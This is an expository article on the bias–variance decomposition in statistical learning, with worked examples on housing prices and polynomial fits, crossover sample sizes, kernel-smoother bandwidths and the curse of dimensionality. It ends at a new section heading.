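# Why bias comes to dominate a learner's error as training data grows

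## What are the bias and variance of a learner?

The bias–variance decomposition splits the expected error of a learning algorithm into three parts: noise, squared bias and variance. Noise is error that no predictor can remove. Squared bias comes from mistakes the algorithm makes consistently, whatever training examples it receives. Variance comes from its sensitivity to the particular examples it receives. The decomposition helps to diagnose why a predictor does badly and whether more data would help. Extra examples usually reduce variance, but they cannot correct a wrong assumption that the algorithm holds fixed, so one would expect bias to make up a growing share of the error above the noise as data sets grow.

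An estate agent wants to predict the sale price of a flat from its floor area. The agent's training set is a record of *n* past sales, each a pair of floor area *x* and price *y*. A learner is an algorithm that turns a training set into a predictor, here a rule that gives a price for any floor area. The least-squares learner picks the straight line with the smallest total squared error on the recorded sales. The *k*-nearest-neighbour learner predicts the average price of the *k* past sales closest in floor area to the flat.

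A learner's model class is the set of predictors it can produce. For least squares in this example, those are all the straight lines, so the learner is simple and can't follow prices that climb steeply for small flats and then level off. The nearest-neighbour learner with a small *k* is flexible, because its predictions can follow almost any pattern in the records, including accidental ones.

Test error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual price on sales outside the training set. Error on the training set is a poor guide to test error, since a one-nearest-neighbour predictor reproduces every recorded price (as long as no two flats share a floor area) but may do badly on a new flat. A learning curve plots test error against *n*.

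All of this assumes that every example is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution, and that the test cases come from the same distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) describe this standard framework in *Statistical Learning Theory* and give drug discovery as an example of where the assumption can fail. Chemists choose by hand which compounds to put through expensive laboratory tests, so the labelled compounds do not represent compounds in general.

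### Retraining the same learner many times

Suppose the agent could draw many training sets from the same market, each with *n* fresh sales, and run the same learner on each. Each run would produce a slightly different predictor, and so a slightly different price for a flat of, say, 80 square metres. Let $D$ be a training set and $\hat f_D(x)$ the prediction at floor area $x$ after training on $D$. Three quantities describe how the learner's predictions behave at $x$.

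The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$, the mean price of all flats with that floor area. The average prediction is $\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_D[\hat f_D(x)]$, the mean over all training sets of size *n*. The bias at $x$ is the difference $\bar f(x) - f^*(x)$. The variance at $x$ is the mean squared distance of the predictions from their average, $\mathbb{E}_D[(\hat f_D(x) - \bar f(x))^2]$.

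The third quantity is the noise, $\sigma^2(x) = \mathbb{E}[(y - f^*(x))^2 \mid x]$. Two flats of 80 square metres rarely sell for the same price, because one may have a new kitchen or an impatient seller, neither of which can be inferred from floor area. The noise therefore depends on which inputs are used. If the agent also recorded the state of the kitchen, some of this variation would become predictable. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give a similar example with labels instead of prices. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, anyone who guesses sex from height alone will be wrong about people of that height at least 40% of the time.

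### The decomposition, step by step

We decompose the expected squared error at $x$, averaged over training sets and over the price of a new flat. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) gives both steps of the derivation.

First hold the training set fixed and insert the best possible prediction between the price and the guess:

$$y - \hat f_D(x) = \big(y - f^*(x)\big) + \big(f^*(x) - \hat f_D(x)\big).$$

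Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, $2\,(y - f^*(x))(f^*(x) - \hat f_D(x))$. Now average over $y$. The second factor stays put, since neither the best prediction nor the trained predictor depends on what this new flat sells for. The first factor averages to zero, because $f^*(x)$ is the mean of $y$ at $x$. The cross term vanishes, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[(y - \hat f_D(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(\hat f_D(x) - f^*(x)\big)^2.$$

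Next let the training set vary, and insert the average prediction into the last term:

$$\hat f_D(x) - f^*(x) = \big(\hat f_D(x) - \bar f(x)\big) + \big(\bar f(x) - f^*(x)\big).$$

Squaring again produces a cross term, and it vanishes for the same reason as before. The factor $\bar f(x) - f^*(x)$ is a constant, the same for every training set, while $\hat f_D(x) - \bar f(x)$ is a deviation from a mean and so averages to zero over training sets. The result is

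$$\mathbb{E}_{D,y}\big[(y - \hat f_D(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2(x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x) - f^*(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat f_D(x) - \bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Averaging each term over floor areas gives the same split for the test error as a whole.

Suppose the price of an 80-square-metre flat has a mean of 300 thousand euros and a standard deviation of 20 thousand. Suppose also that the least-squares lines from many training sets predict 312 thousand on average for such a flat, with a standard deviation of 9 thousand. In squared thousands of euros, the noise is 400, the squared bias is 144 and the variance is 81. They add up to 625, and the square root of that gives a typical error of 25 thousand euros.

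The derivation does not depend on fitting straight lines or on any particular learner. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents the decomposition as an identity that holds for any estimator under very mild conditions. It does depend on squared error, and scoring a classifier by the share of examples it labels wrongly requires other definitions of bias and variance. Some authors leave out the noise term because they measure error against $f^*$ instead of observed outcomes.

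### A property of the learner, not of one model

Bias and variance describe a learner at a given training-set size, not any single predictor it produces. One of the agent's lines might happen to predict 301 thousand euros for the 80-square-metre flat, almost exactly right, but the learner's bias at that point would still be 12 thousand. One trained model and one test error are therefore not enough to determine how much of the error is bias.

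The definition also includes the training-set size *n*. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) adopts Kohavi and Wolpert's description of variance as how much the learner's guess "bounces around for the different training sets of the given size". Both bias and variance may change with *n*. For example, the bias of the one-nearest-neighbour learner depends on how many sales are on record. With few sales, the nearest one may be a much larger or smaller flat. As records accumulate, the nearest sale gets closer, and Geman and colleagues note that the bias goes to zero under reasonable conditions.

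Besides the choice of examples, variance can come from noise in the training labels and from random behaviour inside the learner, such as the random starting weights of a neural network (Dietterich and Kong, *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*).

### How to estimate them

Researchers who generate their own data can carry out the thought experiment. Geman and colleagues did so with points in a rectangle that a sine curve divided into two classes, coded +0.9 and −0.9. They had written the rule that assigned the classes, so they knew the best prediction at every point. They generated 100 training sets of 100 points, trained the learner on each, and averaged the 100 predictions at every location. The squared gap between that average and the best prediction estimated the squared bias, and the scatter around the average estimated the variance.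 In a version of the task with a blurred boundary, a small neural network with five hidden units (internal computing elements) had a squared bias of about 0.05 and a variance of about 0.13, so variance made up most of its error above the noise at that sample size.

The same method showed how one design choice, the number of neighbours *k*, affects bias and variance. As *k* went from one to ten, squared bias rose and variance fell. Total error was lowest with two or three neighbours when the boundary was sharp, and with eight or nine when it was blurred, because there was more randomness to average out.

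Bias and variance are harder to estimate on real data, because we can't draw many new data sets from the same source and don't know $f^*$. Geman and colleagues had 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, which they corrupted by flipping each pixel with probability 0.2. They set 600 digits aside for testing and drew training sets of 200 from the other 600, usually 100 times for the nearest-neighbour learner and 50 times for the slower neural networks. Two such training sets share about 67 digits on average, so they resemble each other more than fresh samples would, and the variance estimate is probably too low. They also used each digit's true label in place of $f^*$, so any real ambiguity in the corrupted images counts as bias.

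When only one modest data set is available, a common substitute is the bootstrap, which draws *n* examples with replacement from the *n* available and treats the result as a new training set. Some examples appear twice and others not at all. Dietterich and Kong used the bootstrap to grow 200 different decision trees from a single sample. They did this to combine the trees by voting, but the resampling is the same.

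### Inductive bias

The word "bias" had another meaning in machine learning before the decomposition arrived. Dietterich and Kong trace it to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 used it for any basis, other than agreement with the training examples, on which a learner prefers one generalization to another. This is now usually called inductive bias, and every learner that generalizes must have one. For example, records of past flat sales are compatible with any price for a flat whose size isn't in the records. A learner can predict that price only if it has some prior preference, such as for straight lines or for similar prices at similar sizes.

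Statistical bias is an amount of error, whereas inductive bias is a preference for some predictors over others, which may be right or wrong for the task. Dietterich and Kong distinguish two forms of inductive bias. An absolute bias rules out some predictors, as least squares rules out curves. A relative bias only ranks them, as when a decision-tree algorithm tries small trees before large ones. If the absolute bias excludes every good approximation to the truth, statistical bias will be high. Their example is a learner that fits straight lines to a sine wave and errs systematically at every bump. Statistical bias can also be high when the model class contains a good predictor, if the relative bias favours worse ones too strongly. If the relative bias is too weak, the learner has too many candidates to choose among, and variance is high.

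A learner's preference is useful when it is correct. If prices rise in a straight line with floor area, restricting the learner to lines reduces variance and adds no statistical bias. So a learner can be strongly biased in Mitchell's sense without being inaccurate on average.

News reports about sexist or discriminatory software use "bias" in a different sense from either of these. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) starts from this difference and develops a taxonomy of the word's many uses.

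### Approximation error and estimation error

Learning theory also divides error in a second way, based on the model class. The best predictor in the class is the one with the lowest expected error, such as the best straight line for the whole housing market. Its excess error over the best possible predictor $f^*$ is the approximation error. The excess error of the learned predictor over the best one in the class is the estimation error. Approximation error does not depend on the training set, and it is zero if the class contains $f^*$. A class that does not contain $f^*$ is misspecified.

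Bias and variance resemble approximation error and estimation error, but Brown and Ali (2024) show in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* that the two pairs are not the same in general. They prove that, for squared error, squared bias equals the approximation error plus a second term, the error of the average predictor minus the error of the best predictor in the class. This term can be negative because the average predictor need not belong to the class. Many authors treat the two pairs as one; von Luxburg and Schölkopf, for example, write that statisticians call the approximation error bias and the estimation error variance.

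A regression stump, for example, predicts one price below some floor area and another above it. Averaging two stumps with different thresholds gives three price levels, which no single stump can produce and which may fit the market better than any stump does. In an experiment with regression trees of increasing depth, Brown and Ali found that bias fell to zero beyond depth six but the approximation error did not. A measured bias of zero therefore does not prove that the model class is adequate.

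Brown and Ali treat the two divisions as numerically equal for ordinary least squares, since the average fitted line is then the best line. But if the class is misspecified and the floor areas are random, the two are only approximately equal at small *n* and get closer as *n* grows.

### Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat's dilemma

Statisticians knew about the tradeoff between bias and variance long before machine learning researchers took it up. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, traces it back to Ulf Grenander, who called it an "uncertainty principle" in 1952. Geman and colleagues brought the bias-variance decomposition to machine learning when enthusiasm for neural networks was high, and used it to argue that much of that enthusiasm was misplaced.

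They accepted that flexible learners are consistent, meaning that error approaches the lowest possible level on any task, given unlimited data and a network that grows slowly enough as the data accumulate. But they objected to the amount of data needed. A learner versatile enough to fit almost anything will also fit the peculiarities of its sample, and in their words "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Reducing that variance would take "prohibitively large" training sets. They thought a training set large enough for reading any legible handwritten character, in any style and lighting, existed only in theory. Faster computers would not help, because the shortage was of examples.

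Their remedy was to build in the right inductive bias. On clean digits, they replaced the nearest-neighbour learner's pixel-by-pixel distance with one that ignores shifts and increases only slightly when a stroke is slightly distorted. This reduced the error rate to well below that of both the original nearest-neighbour learner and a neural network.

Geman and colleagues' claim about flexible networks has not held up in the form they gave it. The decomposition adds the two terms together, but it doesn't require one to rise when the other falls. Neal measured both terms in networks of increasing width and found that both can decrease together. He also pointed out that variance had already dipped for the larger networks in the 1992 experiments, a dip that Geman and colleagues had attributed to training that stopped before it converged. Their argument about sample size is separate, and they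 allowed an exception to it. They wrote that a lender with many thousands of past loans and only 20 or so facts about each applicant has enough data for a flexible learner, and that a simple linear model could well be too biased for the job. They regarded such abundance as "rather uncommon".

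## Why should bias dominate once there is enough data?

With as many past loans as Geman and colleagues' lender has, little variance is left, and most of a wrong linear model's error above the noise is bias. The reasoning extends to any learner that satisfies four premises:

1. The training examples and the test cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
2. The model class stays the same at every training-set size.
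3. Variance falls roughly as $V/n$, where $V$ is a constant.
4. As $n$ grows, squared bias tends to a limit $B$ that is greater than zero.

Let $b_n$ be the squared bias after training on $n$ examples. The bias share is then

$$\frac{b_n}{b_n + V/n}.$$

As $n$ grows, $V/n$ goes to zero and $b_n$ goes to $B$. The numerator and denominator of the bias share both approach $B$, so the share tends to 1. Test error is the sum of the noise, $b_n$ and $V/n$, so it levels off at the noise plus $B$. Brain and Webb apply the same reasoning to classifiers in their hypothesis about large data sets.

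The ratio $V/B$ determines how soon bias dominates. Once $b_n$ is close to $B$, the bias share passes one half at about $n = V/B$ and reaches 90% at about $n = 9V/B$.

Only the statements about variance and squared bias enter this calculation. Independent draws and a fixed model class are the reasons for expecting variance and bias to behave that way. (The nearest-neighbour learner's class is not fixed, which is why its bias can vanish.)

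### A line fitted to a slight curve

Suppose $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the best possible prediction is $f^*(x) = x + 0.3x^2$, and the noise has variance 1. Two learners use least squares. One fits a straight line, which has two coefficients, and the other fits a quadratic, which has three. The quadratics include $f^*$ but the lines do not, so the line is misspecified.

The best line is easy to find. Over this range $x^2$ is uncorrelated with $x$ and has mean 1/3, so the best a line can do with the term $0.3x^2$ is to replace it with the constant 0.1. The best line is therefore $0.1 + x$. It is too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends, and its mean squared gap from the curve is

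$$B = 0.09\;\mathbb{E}\big[(x^2 - \tfrac13)^2\big] = 0.09\left(\tfrac15 - \tfrac19\right) = 0.008.$$

That is less than 1% of the noise variance. Nobody would notice the bend in a scatter plot of 100 points.

### Why large samples lead to similar predictions

Least squares depends on the training set only through a few averages, which for the line are the averages of $x$, $x^2$, $y$ and $xy$. By the law of large numbers, each average approaches its expected value as independent examples accumulate, and its typical deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Two large samples from the same source therefore have nearly the same averages. The fitted coefficients depend smoothly on those averages, so the two fitted lines and their predictions are also nearly the same. Variance is a squared deviation, so it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

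In the example, the fitted slope has a standard deviation of about 0.17 with 100 training examples and 0.017 with 10,000. At $x = 1$ the best line predicts 1.1, although the true mean is 1.3. With 100 examples, predictions at that point have a standard deviation of about 0.20, so a fitted line can easily pass through the true mean by chance. With 10,000 examples the standard deviation is 0.02, and nearly all the fitted lines predict between 1.06 and 1.14, well below the true mean.

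Independence matters because an example that partly repeats another adds less information to an average. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention time series, where training examples often come from overlapping windows of one sequence. If the distribution drifts, the averages have no fixed value to converge to.

The test cases also have to come from the same distribution as the training data, even when the model class is correct. In *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2019) fitted a tenth-degree polynomial to 10,000 noisy points generated from another tenth-degree polynomial, with inputs between 0 and 1. The fit predicted well across that range but deteriorated quickly beyond about 1.05.

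### How fast the variance of least squares falls

For least squares with $p$ coefficients and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance is about $\sigma^2 p/n$. The $n$ training outcomes form one point in $n$-dimensional space, and least squares projects that point onto the $p$-dimensional subspace of outcomes that the model can produce. Independent noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, so the projection keeps a total noise variance of $p\sigma^2$. This averages to $\sigma^2 p/n$ per training point, whatever the shape of the true curve.

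The result is exact at the training inputs. New inputs can fall where the training set has few examples, which makes predictions there less stable. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, calculate the extra variance for normally distributed inputs, and it brings the total to

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n - p - 1}.$$

With three coefficients and 100 examples, this is about 4% more than $\sigma^2 p/n$. With 50 coefficients, it is about twice $\sigma^2 p/n$, so the simple law is accurate only when $n$ is well above $p$. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated inputs with heavy tails in the 50-coefficient case, and the variance was higher still.

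No other learner could avoid this cost without knowing something about the coefficients. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that when the linear model is correct, no method can guarantee an expected excess error below $\sigma^2 p/(n-p+1)$ for all possible coefficients, whatever the distribution of the inputs. The matching upper bounds require reasonably spread-out inputs. If all the training inputs happened to coincide, for example, least squares would have no unique line to fit.

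Misspecification also adds a little variance. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a noiseless curve. Lines fitted to two samples of five points from the curve differ, because each line depends on which parts of the curve its sample covers. If the true relationship were straight, both samples would produce the same line.

Mourtada's bound for the misspecified case has a leading term that includes both sources of variance. For a line with inputs uniform between −1 and 1, it is

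$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \ell(x)\big)^2\,(1 + 3x^2)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the best line and the factor $1 + 3x^2$ gives more weight to points near the ends, which have more influence on the fit. In the example this works out at $2.02/n$. The noise contributes 2, one for each coefficient, and the misfit contributes the remaining 0.02. Both parts shrink as $1/n$, so a wrong model class does not stop the variance from vanishing.

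### What a misspecified model converges to

The lines from large samples resemble each other, but we still need to know what they converge to. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied this question for maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Classical theory assumed that the model included the true distribution. White built on earlier work by Berk and Huber to give a unified treatment of the case where it does not, and found that the estimates still converge to a well-defined limit.

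A short derivation appears in Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes. Let $g$ be the true distribution and $p_\theta$ the model's distribution with parameter $\theta$. Maximum likelihood picks the $\theta$ with the highest average log-probability on the data. By the law of large numbers,

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \log p_\theta(z_i) \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_g[\log g(z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

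where $z_i$ is the $i$th observation and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The first term on the right does not depend on $\theta$. Making the left-hand side as large as possible therefore amounts, in the limit, to making the divergence as small as possible. Under some regularity conditions, and provided that one member of the model is closest to the truth, the estimate converges to that member.

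When the model assumes normal noise of constant variance, maximum likelihood is the same as least squares, and the closest member is the one with the lowest expected squared error. The fitted lines in the example therefore converge to $0.1 + x$. White warned that the limit may not equal the quantity an analyst wants to know. Here the slope converges to 1, the true coefficient of $x$, but the intercept converges to 0.1, although the true constant is zero.

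White's variance formula should be treated with more caution than the result about the limit. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) credits White with pioneering this analysis in econometrics but notes a mistake in one term of the formula.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf distinguish two kinds of consistency. A learner is consistent with respect to its class if its error approaches that of the best predictor in the class as the training data grows, and Bayes-consistent if its error approaches the lowest possible. The line learner is consistent with respect to lines but not Bayes-consistent, and the gap between the two limits is the approximation error of 0.008. A learner whose search fails to find the best predictor in its class would level off above that predictor's error.

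The limit also depends on where the inputs lie, as Buja and colleagues emphasize. If the inputs were instead uniform between 0 and 1, with the same curve and noise, the best line would be $1.3x - 0.05$ and $B$ would be 0.0005, one sixteenth of its earlier value. $B$ shrinks because almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range.

### The bias share in the example

To leading order, the line has an excess error of $0.008 + 2.02/n$. The quadratic has no bias and an excess error of $3/n$.

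| Training examples | Line: squared bias | Line: variance | Line: bias share | Line: excess error | Quadratic: excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.0202 | 28% | 0.0282 | 0.0300 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.0020 | 80% | 0.0100 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.0002 | 97.5% | 0.0082 | 0.0003 |

Bias makes up more than half of the line's excess error beyond about 253 examples, and almost all of it by 10,000. At that point, collecting another 90,000 examples would reduce the line's error by less than 0.0002, while changing from a line to a quadratic would reduce the error by about 0.008.

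Bias dominates only the part of the error that exceeds the noise. The line's total test error is 1.028 with 100 examples and 1.008 with 10,000, and nearly all of it is noise in both cases. Whether reducing the error by 0.008 is worthwhile depends on the application.

Training error approaches the same level from below. With 100 examples, the line's expected error on the training set is about 0.988, because the line has partly fit the noise in those examples. With 10,000 examples, it is just under 1.008. Mehta and colleagues say the two curves typically converge like this when a model class cannot represent the truth. They call the common value the model's bias, which equals $B$ when there is no noise.

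### The crossover point

With 100 examples the line is slightly more accurate than the quadratic, even though the quadratic has the correct form. With 1,000 it is much less accurate. To find where the order changes, write the excess error of each learner as its limiting squared bias plus its variance and set the two equal:

$$B_{\text{simple}} + \frac{V_{\text{simple}}}{n} = B_{\text{flexible}} + \frac{V_{\text{flexible}}}{n}.$$

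Solving for $n$ gives the crossover point:

$$n^* = \frac{V_{\text{flexible}} - V_{\text{simple}}}{B_{\text{simple}} - B_{\text{flexible}}}.$$

The numerator is the variance that flexibility adds, and the denominator is the bias it removes. In the example, $n^* = (3 - 2.02)/0.008$, or about 122.

With 100 examples, the quadratic's estimate of the coefficient on $x^2$ has a standard deviation of about 0.34, which is larger than the true value of 0.3. Estimating the coefficient from so few points therefore adds more error than leaving the term out. The standard deviation falls to 0.3 at about 125 examples, close to the crossover point.

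For least squares, $V$ is roughly $\sigma^2 p$. The crossover point therefore rises with the noise variance and with the number of extra coefficients, and falls as the simple learner's misfit grows. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Approximate crossover point |
|---|---|
| None | 122 |
| Noise variance of 4 instead of 1 | 500 |
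| Curve with $0.15x^2$ instead of $0.3x^2$ | 500 |
| Tenth-degree polynomial instead of a quadratic | 1,120 |
| Inputs between 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1 | 2,000 |

Doubling the standard deviation of the noise has the same effect as halving the bend, because only the ratio of the misfit to the noise matters. The tenth-degree polynomial can also represent the true curve, but it has eight more coefficients than the quadratic, and each adds to the variance.

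Mehta and colleagues found the same reversal when they fitted polynomials to simulated data. With 100 training points, the tenth-degree polynomial predicted worse than a line or a cubic, even when a tenth-degree polynomial had generated the data. With 10,000 points, it predicted best of the three.

A crossover point exists only if the flexible learner has higher variance and lower limiting bias. If both learners are correctly specified, for instance, the simpler one has lower error at every sample size, although the difference shrinks towards zero.

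The crossover point can come before or after bias starts to dominate the simple learner's error. The quadratic overtakes the line when bias makes up only about 33% of the line's excess error, while the tenth-degree polynomial doesn't overtake it until that share is about 82%. Between roughly 253 and 1,120 examples, most of the line's excess error is bias, but the line still does better than the tenth-degree polynomial. A high bias share is a reason to look for a better model class, but it does not guarantee that a particular flexible learner will do better.

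### What does not follow

Bias makes up a growing share of the error only because the variance shrinks. The line's squared bias stays at 0.008 in every row of the first table. Total error keeps falling too, though by less and less.

A correctly specified learner need not become bias-dominated. For any set of training inputs that determines a unique fit, the least-squares quadratics average exactly to the true curve, so their bias share is zero with 100 examples or a million. Some correctly specified learners are biased at first, such as least squares with a fixed penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. As data accumulate, the penalty matters less, and squared bias falls as $1/n^2$ while variance falls only as $1/n$, so the bias share tends to zero.

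The number of examples that counts as "large" also depends on the problem. With 1,000 examples, the line's bias share is 80% if the inputs lie between −1 and 1, but 20% if they lie between 0 and 1 and the curve and noise stay the same.

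## What if the learner becomes more flexible as data grows?

Bias's share of the error tends to 1 when the model class stays fixed. But many learners use a larger training set to fit finer patterns, so their bias shrinks along with their variance. Whether bias comes to dominate then depends on which shrinks faster.

### Trees that grow with the data

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the inputs, such as whether the floor area exceeds 70 square metres, and makes one prediction at each end point, or leaf. Most programs then prune the tree by removing branches that don't seem to improve its accuracy. In *Overpruning Large Decision Trees* (1991), Catlett grew and pruned classification trees in ten domains, using either a full training set of 3,000 or 5,000 examples or a random half of it. Over 20 repetitions per domain, the full set gave a lower average error rate in all ten, and its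 trees were about 30–90% larger than those from the half set.

In one domain the task was to tell which of two numbers is larger. The boundary between the two answers is a diagonal line, which a tree that tests one number at a time can only approximate with a staircase. Finer steps require more leaves. Increasing the training set from 2,500 to 5,000 examples reduced the error rate from 2.27% to 1.58%. With a fixed number of leaves, the error would eventually have levelled off.

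The extra leaves accounted for only part of the improvement. Catlett also cut the trees from the full training sets back to the size of trees grown on a tenth of the data, using the full set to prune both. The cut-back trees were still more accurate than the trees grown on less data in nine of the ten domains, because more examples had led to better questions in the trees.

A larger decision tree is not always more accurate. In *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, Oates and Jensen (1997) tested five pruning methods on 19 data sets and found that tree size often kept growing in proportion to *n* after accuracy had stopped improving. According to Tingfu Chen, in a summary with the same title, this happened on 16 of the 19 data sets with the standard pruning method. Trees grown at the point where accuracy levelled off were on average 38% smaller than the final trees,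 and their accuracy was less than 0.2 percentage points lower.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Oates and Jensen treated accuracy as level once it was within 1% of its final value, and six of Catlett's ten improvements were smaller than one percentage point. We can't tell from the number of leaves in a tree how much bias has fallen, but for a kernel smoother, a short calculation gives both bias and variance.

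### The best bandwidth keeps the bias share constant

A kernel smoother's prediction at $x$ is a weighted average of the training outcomes, with more weight on examples near $x$. The simplest version averages the outcomes of all the examples within a distance $h$ of $x$. This distance is called the bandwidth, and a smaller bandwidth makes the learner more flexible.

Take one input first, with examples spread evenly around $x$. If the true curve is smooth, its value at a distance $u$ from $x$ is approximately

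$$f^*(x+u) \approx f^*(x) + u\,f^{*\prime}(x) + \tfrac12 u^2 f^{*\prime\prime}(x).$$

Averaging over the window from $-h$ to $h$ cancels the middle term, because examples on the left offset those on the right. The mean of $u^2$ is $h^2/3$, so the bias is $h^2 f^{*\prime\prime}(x)/6$, and its square is proportional to $h^4$. If the examples are spread unevenly, the bias has another term. *Lecture 7* (Yen-Chi Chen, 2025) shows that this term is also of order $h^2$, so the power of $h$ stays the same.

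The variance depends on how many examples the window contains. With $d$ inputs, the window's volume is proportional to $h^d$, so it contains a number of examples proportional to $nh^d$. Averaging that many independent outcomes divides the noise variance by their number. The excess error is therefore

$$a h^4 + \frac{b}{n h^d},$$

where $a$ depends on the curvature of the target and $b$ on the noise. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2019), in *Nonparametric Regression*, give the same form with explicit constants.

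To find the best bandwidth, set the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero and multiply by $h$:

$$4\,a h^4 = d\,\frac{b}{n h^d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\text{squared bias}}{\text{variance}} = \frac d4.$$

Increasing $h$ by 1% raises squared bias by about 4% and lowers variance by about $d$%. At the best bandwidth these two changes cancel. The sample size does not appear in the ratio, so the bias share is

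$$\frac{d}{d+4}$$

whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. It is 20% with one input and about 71% with ten.

The best bandwidth shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, and squared bias and variance then both fall as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. This is slower than the $1/n$ rate of least squares, because a shrinking window includes only some of the new examples.

The share of $d/(d+4)$ also assumes that squared bias is proportional to $h^4$. If it is proportional to $h^p$, the same calculation gives $d/(d+p)$. Tibshirani and Wasserman point out that windows near the edge of the data are lopsided, so the effect of the slope no longer cancels there and the average squared bias is of order $h^3$. The share with one input is then 25%. Fitting a line within each window, instead of taking an average, removes this edge effect and restores $h^4$.

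### If nobody retunes the bandwidth

A fixed bandwidth brings back the original prediction. The squared bias $ah^4$ no longer changes, while the variance falls as $1/n$.

The table compares two smoothers at $x = 0$ on the curve from the earlier example, $x + 0.3x^2$, with noise variance 1 and inputs uniform between −1 and 1. One uses the best bandwidth at every sample size, and the other keeps the best bandwidth for 1,000 examples. The squared bias is $0.01h^4$ and the variance is about $1/(nh)$. The table leaves out a small extra variance, at most 8%, from the slope of the curve within the window.

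| Training examples | Best bandwidth | Retuned: excess error | Retuned: bias share | Fixed at 0.48: excess error | Fixed at 0.48: bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.0026 | 20% | 0.0026 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.00041 | 20% | 0.00073 | 71% |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.000066 | 20% | 0.00054 | 96% |

The least-squares quadratic, which has the correct form, has an excess error of about $2.25/n$ at the same point. With 1,000 examples that is 0.00225, only slightly lower than the smoother's error. With 100,000 examples it is 0.0000225, about a third of the retuned smoother's error, so the smoother's flexibility adds error here even when its bandwidth is ideal.

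Bandwidths can also shrink too slowly or too quickly. Wei Li's lecture slides describe a bandwidth above the optimal rate as bias-dominant and one below it as variance-dominant. Both cases can occur under a common rule for nearest neighbours, which averages the $k = \sqrt n$ nearest examples. The variance falls as $n^{-1/2}$, and for a smooth target, away from the edges, the squared bias falls as $n^{-2/d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With fewer than four inputs, the squared bias falls faster than the variance, so the bias share tends to zero. With more than four, it falls more slowly and the share tends to 1, even though the total error still goes to zero.

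If bias makes up a growing share of the error, the model class may be wrong, or the learner may be gaining flexibility too slowly.

### Why progress is slow with many inputs

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a cube, and a neighbourhood covers a tenth of the range of each input. With one input it contains a tenth of the examples, but with ten inputs it contains only one in ten billion. To contain 1% of the examples with ten inputs, a neighbourhood would have to cover 63% of the range of every input, which is too wide to be local.

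The error rate $n^{-4/(d+4)}$ reflects this. The table shows how much more data a well-tuned smoother needs to reduce its excess error.

| Inputs | Bias share | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.4 times as much | 18 times |
| 2 | 33% | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 4 | 50% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 10 | 71% | 11 times | 3,200 times |
| 20 | 83% | 64 times | 1 million times |

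With 10 or 20 input variables, bias dominates from the start because neighbourhoods have to be wide. Extra data reduces that bias very slowly.

Tibshirani and Wasserman cite a theorem that no other learner can guarantee a faster rate if it can assume only that the target has bounded curvature. *Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model* (2024) notes that keeping the kernel smoother's error below a fixed level requires the number of examples to grow exponentially with $d$.

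Real problems may be easier because they have more structure. If the inputs lie on a smooth surface with only $r$ dimensions, $r$ replaces $d$ in the variance. The target may also depend on only a few combinations of the inputs. For that case, Conn and Li (2017) prove in *An Oracle Property of The Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Estimator* that a smoother whose window can stretch in different directions achieves a convergence rate set by the number of combinations, without knowing the combinations in advance.

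At the other extreme, an input may be a whole curve, such as a day's temperature record, which has infinitely many dimensions. Let $\varphi(h)$ be the probability that a random example falls within distance $h$ of $x$. The variance is now proportional to $1/(n\varphi(h))$, and the earlier calculation gives

$$\frac{\text{squared bias}}{\text{variance}} = \frac{h\,\varphi'(h)}{4\,\varphi(h)}.$$

When $\varphi(h)$ is proportional to $h^d$, the ratio is $d/4$ again. For random curves, $\varphi$ typically falls faster than any power of $h$, so the ratio grows without limit as the bandwidth shrinks. Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2016) show in *Convergence Rates for Kernel Regression in Infinite Dimensional Spaces* that bias and variance can shrink at different rates even when the total error falls as fast as possible. For curves resembling Brownian motion (a jagged random path), and a target that changes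 at most in proportion to the distance between curves, squared error falls only as $1/\log n$, so going from a thousand examples to a million would halve it.

### Universal consistency promises no speed

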